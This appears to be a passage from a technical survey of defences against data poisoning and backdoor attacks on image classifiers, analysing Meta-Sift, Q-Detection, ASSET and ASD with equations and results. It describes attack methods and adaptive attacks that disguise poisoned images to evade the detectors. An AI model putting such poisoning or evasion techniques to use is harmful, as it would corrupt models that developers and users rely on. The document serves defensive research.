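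The drawback is that two samples with the same loss get the same weight, however different they look. If the network learns to lower the weight steadily as the loss rises, ranking samples from highest to lowest weight is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest loss. The weights then affect the ranking only by changing the classifier, which learns less from samples with low weights. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the classifier produces its losses.

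### One round of training

Zeng and colleagues first train the classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every sample counting equally. They call this the warm-up. A second pass then trains the classifier and the weighting network together. For each batch of $n$ samples, there are four steps:

1. *Virtual update.* Take one trial step on the weighted loss, from the classifier $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
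2. *Gradient sampling.* Choose which layers of the classifier to include in the next calculation.
3. *Meta-update.* Test $\theta'$ on the same batch and adjust $\psi$ to improve the outer objective.
4. *Actual update.* Go back to $\theta$ and take a real training step with the new weights.

The trial step, with learning rate $\alpha$, is

$$\theta'=\theta-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^nS(L_j(\theta);\psi)\,\nabla L_j(\theta)$$

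This is unrolling reduced to a single step. The method computes how the weights would change the classifier over one step, instead of training the classifier to the end for each choice of weights. The hypergradient therefore takes little compute, but it barely reflects patterns that the classifier picks up only over hundreds of steps.

The indirect part of this one-step hypergradient is easier to read as a sum of products. With $S_j$ for the weight of sample $j$, it is

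$$\frac{\partial L_i(\theta')}{\partial\psi}=-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\big[\nabla L_i(\theta')\cdot\nabla L_j(\theta)\big]\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial\psi}$$

The bracket is large when samples $i$ and $j$ would push the classifier in the same direction, so that training on $j$ lowers the loss on $i$. If $i$ is mostly held out, a high loss on $i$ improves the outer objective, which therefore favours a lower weight for $j` as well. Poisoned images share a trigger and a target label and probably push the classifier in similar directions, so once some of them have low weights, the weights of the others should tend to fall too. But the weighting network limits this effect because it cannot lower the weight of one sample without lowering that of every other sample with the same loss.

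Passing this calculation back through every layer takes a lot of computation, so Meta-Sift uses only some of the last layers. For each of these, a small extra network called the gradient sampler uses the layer's gradient to determine whether to include it. The samplers learn during the same pass, from the gradient of the outer objective.

The paper gives the meta-update as $\hat\psi=\psi-\beta g_\psi$, where $g_\psi$ is the gradient of the outer objective. This is gradient descent, although the outer problem is a maximisation. As written, the update would raise the weights of samples with a high loss, and the method would tend to select mislabelled images first. The published results show the opposite, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. An implementation should use a plus sign or minimise the negative of the objective.

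The starting values of the weights are unclear. Zeng and colleagues write that the weights are all ones at first and that the warm-up encourages this. But the warm-up changes only the classifier, and the network that produces the weights usually returns values near one half when it is new. If the weights do start at one half, the indirect part is present from the first step. The direct part probably still dominates, because the indirect part is multiplied by the small learning rate, so the first move should again be against samples with a high loss.

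### Stopping before the optimum

The practical version drops both constraints. Meta-Sift balances the classes at the end by taking the same number of top-weighted samples from each, or by keeping the original proportions if the dataset's classes are unequal. It never enforces the minimum size of the training part. Zeng and colleagues instead rely on the high starting weights and stop after one pass, when most weights should still be high.

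The optimum of the unconstrained problem is useless. If all weights are zero, the weighted training loss is zero for every classifier, so any classifier solves the inner problem. One that gives each of CIFAR-10's ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$ per image, or about 115,000 over the dataset. The split that the defender wants holds out 2,500 BadNets images. Zeng and colleagues found in one test that a model trained on clean data had an average loss of 5.1 on poisoned images. At that rate, the 2,500 images would contribute only about 12,800.

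A solver that ran long enough could therefore push all the weights towards zero. As with MSPC, a better solver could make the method worse. The final selection is somewhat less sensitive to this because it uses only the order of the weights. The method still works if all the weights fall, as long as the weights of the cleanest samples fall least.

### Backdoors that the classifier learns early

Meta-Sift treats a high loss as suspicious, whereas ABL treats a low loss as suspicious because a trigger is often easier to learn than an image's content. If Meta-Sift's classifier has learned the trigger during the warm-up, the poisoned images have a low loss and get high weights.

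The two rules can even succeed on the same data. Zeng and colleagues tested five rankings, including Loss-Scan, which uses ABL's signal and selects the images with the highest loss after five passes. For BadNets on GTSRB, a collection of about 39,000 German traffic signs, Loss-Scan's selection contained about a quarter as much poison as a random one, so most of the poisoned images had reached a low loss by then. Yet Meta-Sift, which prefers low-loss images, found a selection with no poison. But when an attacker assigned random labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, about nine in ten of the images that Loss-Scan selected had wrong labels. Wrong labels without a trigger are hard to learn, so a high loss in that case indicates a wrong label rather than a clean image.

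One explanation for the GTSRB results is timing. Meta-Sift passes through the data only twice, and the classifier may learn the trigger between the second pass and the fifth. This fits the advice of Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *Meta-Sift*, a short guide to their released code, that the classifier should reach only about 50% accuracy on GTSRB during the warm-up, compared with over 90% after full training. By then it must have learned the classes well enough to detect a contradictory label, but not yet the trigger that explains the label.

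The other explanation is that, after training, Meta-Sift randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image before assigning it a weight. Zeng and colleagues argue that the prediction for a clean image stays the same under such changes, so samples with consistently high weights are more likely to be clean. The changes can also shift or damage a trigger. If this removes the trigger patch from a picture of a frog labelled "truck", the label is no longer plausible and the image's loss goes up.

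### Averaging over several sifters

The result of a single run depends on the random order of the batches, so Meta-Sift trains several classifiers, each paired with a weighting network. Zeng and colleagues call each pair a sifter. Each sifter assigns weights to the images in a differently altered copy of the dataset. Meta-Sift then averages the weights for each image and selects the images with the highest averages in each class. The released code trains five sifters by default.

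The effect of the averaging is large. On CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poison, Zeng and colleagues measured how many images the method could select before a poisoned one appeared:

| Sifters | Largest selection without poison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 2,740 |
| 5 | 5,170 |
| 10 | 5,330 |

The random alterations matter even more. Without them, the largest clean selection was 280 images, far short of the 1,000 that many defences need. Horizontal flips alone raised it to 1,780, and cropping combined with blurring raised it to 4,990. Vertical flips alone lowered it to 150, perhaps because an upside-down truck is hard to recognise even when it is clean.

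The other five rankings never got beyond 150 clean images, with or without the alterations, so the alterations alone do not explain Meta-Sift's result. But its bi-level training on its own reached only 280. Most of its success against BadNets in this test therefore comes from combining the two. Zeng and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the alterations and the averaging but replaces the learned weights with a plain ranking by low loss after two passes. That comparison would show how much the second optimisation problem contributes.

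### Results on four datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 in twelve settings. Nine were backdoor attacks, including BadNets, Blend, Narcissus and the label-consistent attack. The other three were random label changes, targeted label changes and Poison Frogs, an attack on particular test images. In each of three runs per setting, Meta-Sift selected 100 images per class, and none of the 1,000 images was poisoned.

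In eight of the twelve settings, only one class contained poison, so the 900 images from the other classes were clean. The test was to find 100 clean images in the target class. Random selection would have included between 10 and 33 poisoned ones, so zero is still a strong result. In the other four settings, 20% of every class was poisoned, and random selection would have included about 200 poisoned images.

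The selections stayed clean at other poisoning ratios, from 1% to 40% of the target class. The 40% result is more impressive than the 1% result, which means little because 100 images drawn at random from a class with 1% poison have a 37% chance of containing none. The method failed when half the samples in the affected classes were poisoned, as expected, because it assumes that most samples are clean. Between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from those classes were poisoned, depending on the attack, compared with 50% in a random draw.

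Meta-Sift also selected 1,000 clean images in every setting on GTSRB, on the face collection PubFig and on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Five sifters took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about 5,400 seconds to fully train an ordinary classifier. The method needs a lot of memory for its several classifiers and altered datasets.

Larger selections are less reliable. On GTSRB, the method could pick about 4,000 images, a tenth of the dataset, without including any with targeted label changes. Against BadNets, it came close to separating clean from poisoned images across the whole dataset. Against Narcissus, purity stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a user can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a base set but too little to train a good classifier.

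The selected images worked well in defences that need a clean base set. The frequency detector caught 88.5% of the BadNets images with 100 images from Meta-Sift and 89.3% with a base set known to be clean. I-BAU reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack on GTSRB to 10.7% with images from Meta-Sift and to 12.6% with random clean ones. With a random base set from the poisoned data, the attack still succeeded 96.6% of the time. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the selected images work slightly better than random clean ones in I-BAU because they are unusually robust to small changes, which would help it reconstruct the trigger.

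The same preference could be a drawback elsewhere. The classifier has seen each image only twice, so the images it already classifies confidently are likely to be the easy ones. A detector that learns what clean data looks like from such a base set may treat unusual clean images as suspicious. The published tests of detectors with Meta-Sift's base sets report how many poisoned images the detectors catch, but not how many clean ones they flag.

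### Attackers, and settings for an unknown attack

An attacker who knows the method could disguise the poisoned images so that they get high weights. Zeng and colleagues tried two such disguises, each based on full knowledge of the dataset and the method. Both fooled the models they were designed for. But the defender trains new sifters on the altered dataset, and these again selected 1,000 images without any poison.

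The disguises also damaged some of the attacks. The success rate of Narcissus fell from 100% to below 10%, so the attacker would have gained little even if the images had gone undetected. Of the two backdoor attacks, the test is informative only for BadNets, which still succeeded about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack on Meta-Sift exists.

The length of the warm-up, the batch size and the learning rate of the weighting network all affect the result, but a defender cannot tune them by counting the poisoned images in the selection, because they do not know which images are poisoned. In their guide, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the defender add their own Narcissus attack to the suspect dataset, at a poisoning ratio of 10%, and adjust the settings until the selection contains none of the added poison. The same settings should then work for the poison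 that was already there.

They chose Narcissus because it was the stealthiest effective attack they knew. The approach gives the defender a measurable target without any clean data, but it tests the method only against the added attack. If the classifier learns the unknown attack's trigger sooner than it learns Narcissus's, the settings may allow too long a warm-up, and the check would not reveal this.

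### A test with pretrained networks

The early-learning problem may be worse when the classifier is pretrained. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied users who download a pretrained network and train only its last three layers on their own data. The researchers used Meta-Sift to select 1% of each class from five datasets, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned.

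The selections often included poisoned images, even for simple attacks. For Blend on GTSRB, with a quarter of the target class poisoned, 16 of the 30 images selected from that class were poisoned, about twice as many as expected from a random draw. The results also varied erratically with the share of the target class that was poisoned. For Blend on CIFAR-10, the method selected no poisoned images when that share was 10%, 15% or 25%. At 20%, 10 of the 62 selected images were poisoned, and at 30%, 68 of 71 were.

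Zhang and colleagues conclude that Meta-Sift fails against three simple attacks, BadNets, Blend and SIG. It did particularly badly on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, when the pretrained network already contained a backdoor with the same trigger. This fits the idea that Meta-Sift works only if the classifier doesn't learn the trigger too early. When both the pretrained network and the training data were poisoned, they found that the classifier learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones in the first few passes.

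The failures on Blend are harder to explain this way. With a clean pretrained network, the classifier learned clean images faster than Blend images, so the poisoned ones should have had the higher loss. The settings could be part of the problem. A pretrained network already extracts useful features, so the new layers may reach the recommended half-trained stage well before the end of one pass. A warm-up that suits an untrained network would then be too long.

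Zhang and colleagues compared Meta-Sift with part of their own method, T-Core. That part selects images that belong to the largest cluster of their class in several layers of the network and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. Its selections were free of poison in 212 of 225 cases. Its success without solving a bi-level problem suggests that there are other ways to find a clean subset than training a classifier on one part of the data and testing it on the other, and that they sometimes work better.

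### Moving the weighting step to quantum hardware

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Detection*, keep Meta-Sift's two objectives but train the weighting network in a different way. They rewrite its training as a quadratic problem over variables that are each 0 or 1:

$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^q}\;x^\top Qx+\sum_i h_ix_i$$

The matrix $Q$ and the numbers $h_i$ describe how the variables interact and which values they are biased toward. Some quantum devices search for solutions to such problems directly by settling into a low-energy state. For each update, the device settles once freely and once while being nudged toward the desired output. The difference between the two states shows how to change the network's connections.

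The binary variables describe units of the weighting network rather than samples, so the quantum device does not search the $2^N$ possible splits of the dataset, where one might have hoped for a large gain. The classifier still runs on ordinary hardware.

He and colleagues tested the method mainly in simulation. They selected 4,000 GTSRB images under three attacks, with poisoning ratios of up to 30%. With 5,000 simulated qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, the selections contained no poison. With 500, the method failed against Narcissus at a ratio of 30% and against BadNets at 10% and 30%, selecting 1.1 to 3.7 times as much poison as a random draw. Meta-Sift selected no poisoned images in any of these tests. Its result against Narcissus was better than Meta-Sift's inventors found on the same dataset, where its selections stayed free of poison only up to about 2,000 images.

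The expected benefit is speed. In one configuration, the simulated version took 69 minutes and Meta-Sift took three. He and colleagues had found a 550-qubit device to be about a thousand times faster than its simulation, and from this they estimate a total of 2.17 minutes on real hardware, which would be less than a minute faster than Meta-Sift. The estimate applies to label changes and to a type of device whose simulator handles at most 600 qubits. To withstand the stronger backdoor attacks, the method needed 5,000 simulated qubits on another type of device.

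## ASSET and ASD: marking suspicious samples while training a detector

ASSET (active separation via offset) is a detector that starts from a base set like the one Meta-Sift selects. Most earlier detectors look for differences between clean and poisoned samples that arise incidentally from ordinary training. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) instead train a separate network to produce such a difference. They use 1,000 clean images, which need no labels.

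### Opposite steps on clean and untrusted data

The simplest version of ASSET alternates between two training steps:

1. Take a batch from the base set and lower a loss on it by gradient descent.
2. Take a batch from the untrusted training set and raise the same loss on it by gradient ascent.

Most untrusted images are clean and resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. No descent step offsets the ascent for poisoned images, so their loss should end up high.

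To see how well this works, let $A_b$ be the average loss on the base set, $A_c$ the average on the clean untrusted images and $A_p$ the average on the poisoned ones. With poisoning ratio $\gamma$, the two steps together try to minimise

$$A_b-\big[(1-\gamma)A_c+\gamma A_p\big]=(A_b-A_c)+\gamma\,(A_c-A_p)$$

If the network treats base images like other clean images, the first difference on the right is zero, and the network minimises the second by giving poisoned images a higher loss than clean ones.

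The loss has to work without labels. Pan and colleagues use the variance of the network's raw class scores, or logits. For $k$ classes with scores $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and mean $\bar f$,

$$L_{\text{var}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big(f_i-\bar f\big)^2$$

An image with the same score for every class has a loss of zero. If one of ten scores is 9 and the others are 0, the loss is 7.29. The detector therefore learns to give clean images similar scores for every class and poisoned images very uneven scores. The loss doesn't depend on which class scores highest, so calculating it requires no label.

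When the untrusted data has labels, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss for the ascent step because it gives good results sooner. Clean images then end up with a loss near 2.3, the value for ten equally likely classes, and poisoned images with a higher one. The descent step still uses the variance because a small random batch may lack some classes, which makes the classification loss less steady.

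### Too few poisoned images, or too slow an attack

This single loop fails at low poisoning ratios because the formula weights the difference between clean and poisoned images by $\gamma$. If 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the weight is 0.0005 and only about one in 16 batches of 128 images contains a poisoned one, so the ascent step depends almost entirely on clean images.

Attacks that a network learns slowly cause a different problem. The detector has to train for a long time to pick up their triggers, and a large detector can memorise the 1,000 base images in that time. It can then give those images a low loss and all other images a high loss, which makes $A_b-A_c$ strongly negative. This lowers the objective without separating poisoned images from clean ones.

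Pan and colleagues tested the single loop on CIFAR-10 with BadNets. At a poisoning ratio of 20%, it had a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 0.8%. At 5%, the TPR was 39% and the FPR 37%, so it flagged clean samples almost as often as poisoned ones.

### A second loop to concentrate the poison

Both problems would largely disappear if the ascent step used only poisoned images. The defender can't do this without already knowing which images are poisoned, but a batch of mostly poisoned images would also help. ASSET therefore runs a second, inner loop before each ascent step to pick the most suspicious images from the current batch.

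The defender first trains an ordinary network on the whole untrusted dataset and freezes it. A small network $M$, with one hidden layer of 128 units, takes the frozen network's outputs for an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. It learns to return 0 for the base batch $B_b$ and 1 for the untrusted batch $B$:

$$\min_M\;-\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{x\in B_b}\ln\big(1-M(x)\big)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\ln M(x)$$

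This is the standard form of the loss. The published version has a sign error.

Clean images appear on both sides, so $M$ cannot satisfy both demands for them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough $M$, the optimal value would be $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ for a clean image, or about 0.49 at a poisoning ratio of 5%, and 1 for a poisoned image whose outputs never occur among clean images. ASSET puts the images with unusually high values into the ascent batch.

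$M$ is small so that it can't memorise the images as the large detector does. It depends on the frozen network having learned useful features, including some trace of the trigger. Clustering detectors use the same kind of evidence, but here the selection doesn't have to include every poisoned image, only a much higher share of them than the original batch contains. For BadNets at 5%, adding the inner loop raised the TPR from 39% to 99.5%.

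### Two automatic thresholds

The number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch, so selecting a fixed number would not suit the inner loop. Pan and colleagues instead convert the outputs of $M$ to adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far a value lies from the middle of its batch and allows for a skewed distribution, and select images that score at least 2. Missing a poisoned image does little harm, because other batches will contain more, but selecting clean images would weaken the separation.

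ASSET chooses its final threshold to catch as many poisoned images as possible. It sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the remaining losses, and flags every image whose loss has a probability density below $10^{-6}$ under that distribution. It doesn't fit two distributions, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, because both tend to fit the clean images when there is little poison. The defender only needs to know that the poisoning ratio is at most 50%.

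Pan and colleagues calculate that this cut-off keeps more than 99.99% of samples from the fitted distribution. The share of clean images it keeps can be lower, because the fit uses only the lower half of the losses and underestimates their spread. If clean losses followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off would fall about 2.3 standard deviations above their true mean, and the method would flag about 1% of clean images. Most of the published FPRs are between 0% and 1%.

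### How far this is a bi-level problem

The inner loop runs inside the outer one, and the detector trains on what the inner loop selects, but the two loops don't form a bi-level problem. In a bi-level problem, the inner solution has to depend on the outer variables, which here are the detector's weights. The inner objective contains only the two batches, the frozen network and $M$, so changing the detector's weights has no effect on it.

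ASSET passes no gradient through the inner solution because, in these equations, that solution doesn't depend on the detector. A defender could in principle run the inner loop on all the batches first, save the selections and train the detector afterwards. ASSET is therefore closer to two optimisation problems in sequence than to the bi-level problem of Meta-Sift or MSPC. It avoids computing a hypergradient, but the detector can't correct a poor selection by the inner loop.

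The outer loop has no convergence guarantee either. Pan and colleagues found that optimising both parts of the objective at the same time was unstable, but that alternating between them worked in practice. They left the theory to future work.

### The argument that a perfect detector exists

Pan and colleagues support their approach with Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics. Suppose a detector has to decide whether a sample comes from a clean distribution $P$ or a poisoned one $Q$. The lowest possible average of its miss rate and false-alarm rate is

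$$\frac12\big(1-\|P-Q\|_{TV}\big)$$

The total variation distance, $\|P-Q\|_{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of samples. If the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. Pan and colleagues argue that triggers do not occur naturally in clean data, so a perfect detector must exist.

The conclusion follows from the assumption, which does not always hold. DFST makes photographs look like sunrises, so a poisoned image can resemble a clean photograph of a real sunrise. A wrong label could still reveal the poisoned image, but not if the detector uses only unlabelled images. With a distance of 0.9, even the best detector would have an average error of 5%.

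Even without overlap, the bound shows only that a perfect detector exists, not how to find it. The same argument would apply to any two classes that don't overlap, such as pictures of cats and pictures of everything else. A defender has 1,000 clean images and an unlabelled mixture, and gradient descent has to find the boundary from those. The bound implies that a perfect detector exists for BadNets at 5% as well as at 20%, yet the single loop was nearly useless at 5%. The bound therefore rules out one reason ASSET might fail, that no perfect detector exists, but the evidence that ASSET works has to come from experiments.

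### Results in three kinds of training

Pan and colleagues tested 56 settings. In the first group, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with ordinary supervised learning. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack whose trigger does not appear in the training images. The table's last two columns give the attack success rate before and after deleting the flagged images and retraining.

| Attack | Poisoning ratio | TPR | FPR | Success before | Success after |
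|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Blend | 5% | 100% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0.4% |
| WaNet | 10% | 90.7% | 8.1% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 92.6% | 1.6% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 76.7% | 1.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 92.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 9.7% |

ASSET's most impressive result is against the Narcissus attack, where it found 23 of the 25 poisoned images. Of the seven competing detectors, one found three and the rest found none, including confusion training, the strongest of the seven on average. ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images, so only about one flag in eight was correct, but it flagged fewer than 200 images in total, which a person could check by hand.

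Pan and colleagues also varied the poisoning ratio from 0.05% to 50% for BadNets and Blend, and ASSET never missed more than 17 poisoned images. When they planted four attacks in the same dataset, each with its own target class, ASSET found between 87% and 100% of the poisoned images from each attack.

The second group of tests used self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from unlabelled images before a final layer is trained on a small labelled set. The attacker poisons the unlabelled images. Clustering detectors can be adapted to this case, but the best competitor found 26% of the poisoned images on average, compared with 95% for ASSET at an FPR of 0.5%. Two of the three attacks barely worked even without a defence. The third, CTRL, hides a faint pattern in the image's frequencies, and ASSET reduced its success rate from 81% to 2.5%. The defender must choose how many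 class scores the detector has without knowing what the network will classify, but any number from 5 to 1,000 gave a TPR above 92% for CTRL.

In transfer learning, the victim starts from a pretrained network and fine-tunes all of it or just the last layer on poisoned data. The pretrained features make poisoned and clean images overlap more, which hurts the clustering detectors. ASSET averaged a TPR of 97.2% and an FPR of 0.5% over four attacks on CIFAR-10. After cleaning, Blend still succeeded on 16% of triggered images and BadNets on 10%, so the protection was weaker than expected from the detection rates.

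The extra training is affordable. On CIFAR-10, ASSET took about 30 minutes on top of the 30 minutes needed to train the frozen network.

### How clean and how similar the base set must be

The size of the base set mattered little in these tests. With only ten base images, ASSET still found 98.2% of the BadNets images and all of the Blend images, with FPRs of about 1% or less. Pan and colleagues tested small base sets only on these two attacks, both at a 5% poisoning rate, so a small base set may not be enough for Narcissus or WaNet.

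Contamination matters much more. These are the results for BadNets with 1,000 base images:

| Poisoned images in the base set | TPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 85.4% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | below 10% |

Training on a poisoned base image lowers the detector's loss on the trigger, which directly counteracts the ascent step. The hand-checked base set in the Meta-Sift example would contain about 13 poisoned images, enough to disable ASSET.

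The base images also have to resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, base images from the related CIFAR-100 collection gave a TPR of 98.6%, and images from STL-10, another set of everyday objects, gave 87.3%. With traffic signs, the method failed completely, with a published TPR of 0% and FPR of 100%. These figures are odd, because the threshold is fitted mostly to clean images and should keep many of them.

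### Informed attackers and later tests

An attacker who knows everything about ASSET, including the base set, can train the same detector and add noise to each poisoned image until its loss is low. Pan and colleagues tried this with all seven attacks. Detection fell considerably in several cases, and the TPR for Narcissus, for example, dropped to 36%. The noise also damaged many of the triggers, and only BadNets still succeeded more than half the time after cleaning. When the attacker had to guess the network's architecture, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time after cleaning.

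Using the flagged images to make the network unlearn the backdoor stopped the remaining attacks, but this depends on accurate flags. In the label-consistent test, ASSET wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images, and unlearning reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 71%.

Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. Lin and colleagues ran ASSET on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice as large as each of the others. Over ten attacks, its TPR averaged 62% and its FPR 26%. It detected only 53% of the BadNets images but 89% of the Narcissus images. When the large class was 100 times the size of the others, the average TPR fell to 8%. The two-to-one imbalance seems too small to explain the whole gap from the original results, so differences in settings may also have contributed.

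*DeDe* (2024), which presents a competing detector for self-supervised networks, describes ASSET's nested loops as unstable over ten epochs of training. It therefore uses ASSET's best epoch for comparison, which a defender could not identify without knowing which samples were poisoned. Even so, ASSET did worse on CTRL than on some other attacks. Together, these tests suggest that ASSET can work very well but may need careful tuning.

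### ASD and its two pools

ASD (adaptively splitting dataset) needs a base set of only 100 images, ten per class on CIFAR-10, but with labels. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, designed it to train a usable classifier directly on poisoned data. It keeps sorting the samples into two pools as it trains. The classifier learns from the images and labels in the clean pool $D_C$, but only from the images in the polluted pool $D_P$:

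$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_C}L_s(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\sum_{x\in D_P}L_u(x;\theta)$$

$L_s$ is a supervised loss, and $L_u$ is an unsupervised loss that compares the classifier's predictions with its own guessed labels. A poisoned frog image in the polluted pool loses its false label "truck", so the network can't learn from it to link the trigger to trucks. A clean image in the polluted pool also loses its label, but the network can still learn from the picture. ASD can therefore still work when it wrongly puts many clean images in the polluted pool.

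On CIFAR-10, training has three stages:

1. For 60 epochs, the clean pool starts with the 100 known images and grows by ten images per class every five epochs. ASD adds those with the lowest loss.
2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, the meta-split chooses the clean pool.

Like Meta-Sift, the first two stages treat high-loss samples as suspicious. The clean pool grows slowly at first and is still only about 2.5% of the dataset after 60 epochs. This slow start is important. When Gao and colleagues made the pool grow much faster, poisoned images got in and the defence could fail, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

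Selecting by class in the first stage keeps a few easy classes from dominating the clean pool. In the second stage it would be harmful, because the target class contains most of the poison and half of that class would still go into the clean pool. With 20% BadNets poison, Gao and colleagues found that selecting by class in the second stage failed to prevent the backdoor.

### Looking one training round ahead

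After the second stage, some clean images still have a high loss because they are hard to recognise. Their losses look just like those of poisoned images, and leaving them out of the clean pool lowers accuracy. The meta-split separates the two groups by how quickly a network learns them.

At each epoch, ASD makes a temporary copy of the classifier and trains it for one pass on the whole untrusted dataset, using all the labels. It then compares each sample's loss before and after this pass. For example, the loss on a hard clean image might fall from 6 to 5, while the loss on a poisoned one falls from 6 to 0.1 because the copy has quickly learned the trigger. The half of the dataset whose loss fell least becomes the new clean pool, which also includes easy images because their loss was already low. ASD then discards the copy, so the actual classifier never learns from the false labels.

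The meta-split combines the signal used by Meta-Sift, a high loss, with the one used by ABL, a rapid fall in loss, because a sample's loss can fall far only if it starts high. The meta-split can use ABL's signal late in training because the classifier has still not learned the trigger by then.

The look-ahead is closely related to the one-step hypergradient in Meta-Sift. Treat the virtual update as a single small step with learning rate $\beta$, from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$, on all $N$ samples. The loss reduction of sample $i$ is then approximately

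$$L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta')\approx\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N\nabla L_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_j(\theta)$$

Meta-Sift's hypergradient contains the same kind of gradient products between pairs of samples. If each sample had its own weight in the virtual step, the right-hand side would also give the decrease in the dataset's total loss per unit of extra weight on sample $i$. The loss reduction is therefore approximately the negative of the one-step hypergradient of the total loss. ASD obtains this reduction by computing each loss twice, without differentiating through the update, and uses it only to rank samples, not to train a weighting network.

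The formula is only a rough match in practice, because one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes about 390 steps. But it explains why the amount of poison matters. Poisoned images have similar gradients, so training on one also lowers the loss on the others. When there are fewer of them, their loss falls less and they look more like hard clean images. Gao and colleagues observed this at a poisoning ratio of 1% when the virtual update changed every layer, and they avoid it by updating only some of the layers.

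### What ASD achieves

Gao and colleagues tested six attacks on three datasets. The poisoning ratio was 5%, or a quarter of the target class for the clean-label attack. The averages were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ASD | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 80.0% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 0.3% |

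Without the third stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 80%, so the meta-split contributes a lot. DBD, an older defence, divides its data in a similar way, and replacing its splitting rule with the meta-split shortened its last stage from 190 epochs to 25. ASD took about 10,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,200 for ABL and nearly 46,000 for DBD.

These results measure how well ASD protects a classifier, but give little evidence of how well it works as a detector. In the last stage, the polluted pool always contains half the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, that is 25,000 images, of which at most 2,500 are poisoned. Treated as a list of suspects, the pool would have a precision of at most 10% and an FPR of at least 47%. To identify the poisoned images, a defender would need a further threshold on the losses, which Gao and colleagues do not test.

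The 100 known images are a weak point. With only ten known images, the Blend and WaNet attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Up to three poisoned images among the 100 did no serious harm, but with four, the Blend and label-consistent attacks succeeded almost every time. A defender without any clean CIFAR-10 images can start from 100 ImageNet images instead, after some extra training. In four tests of this version, Gao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at most 3.5% of the time.

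Gao and colleagues also designed a trigger so that a network would learn poisoned images as slowly as clean ones. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time against ASD. They had optimised the trigger on a separately trained clean network, and they suspect that its effect did not carry over to the classifier in ASD.

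## Poisoned samples as a maximum-sum submatrix

MSPC, Meta-Sift, ASSET and ASD each assume that poisoned images have some distinguishing trait, such as a prediction that stays the same when the image is brightened or a loss that falls unusually fast. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that every detector needs an assumption of this kind. It assumes that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature in the data, which turns the search for poisoned images into a maximum-sum submatrix problem. Each sample still has a 0-or-1 indicator, but there is no inner problem to solve again for every split.

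### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an approach from robust statistics. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that they are roughly normally distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, nothing distinguishes a trigger from the features that images naturally contain.

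They give two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Networks trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is correct. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary network predict "tennis ball", as if it had a backdoor, although the training data contained no poisoned samples.

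Natural triggers like this can be quite strong. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes one about 22 by 22 pixels, a fifth the size of the patch in a deliberately poisoned ImageNet model. Natural triggers also cause false alarms in tools that scan trained networks for backdoors. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but only by assuming that a planted trigger's features differ from those that distinguish the victim class from the target class.

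The hat example is meant to show that detection requires knowledge from outside the dataset, not that detection is impossible. A detector may be able to use traces left by digital pasting, or a defender may know where the cat pictures came from.

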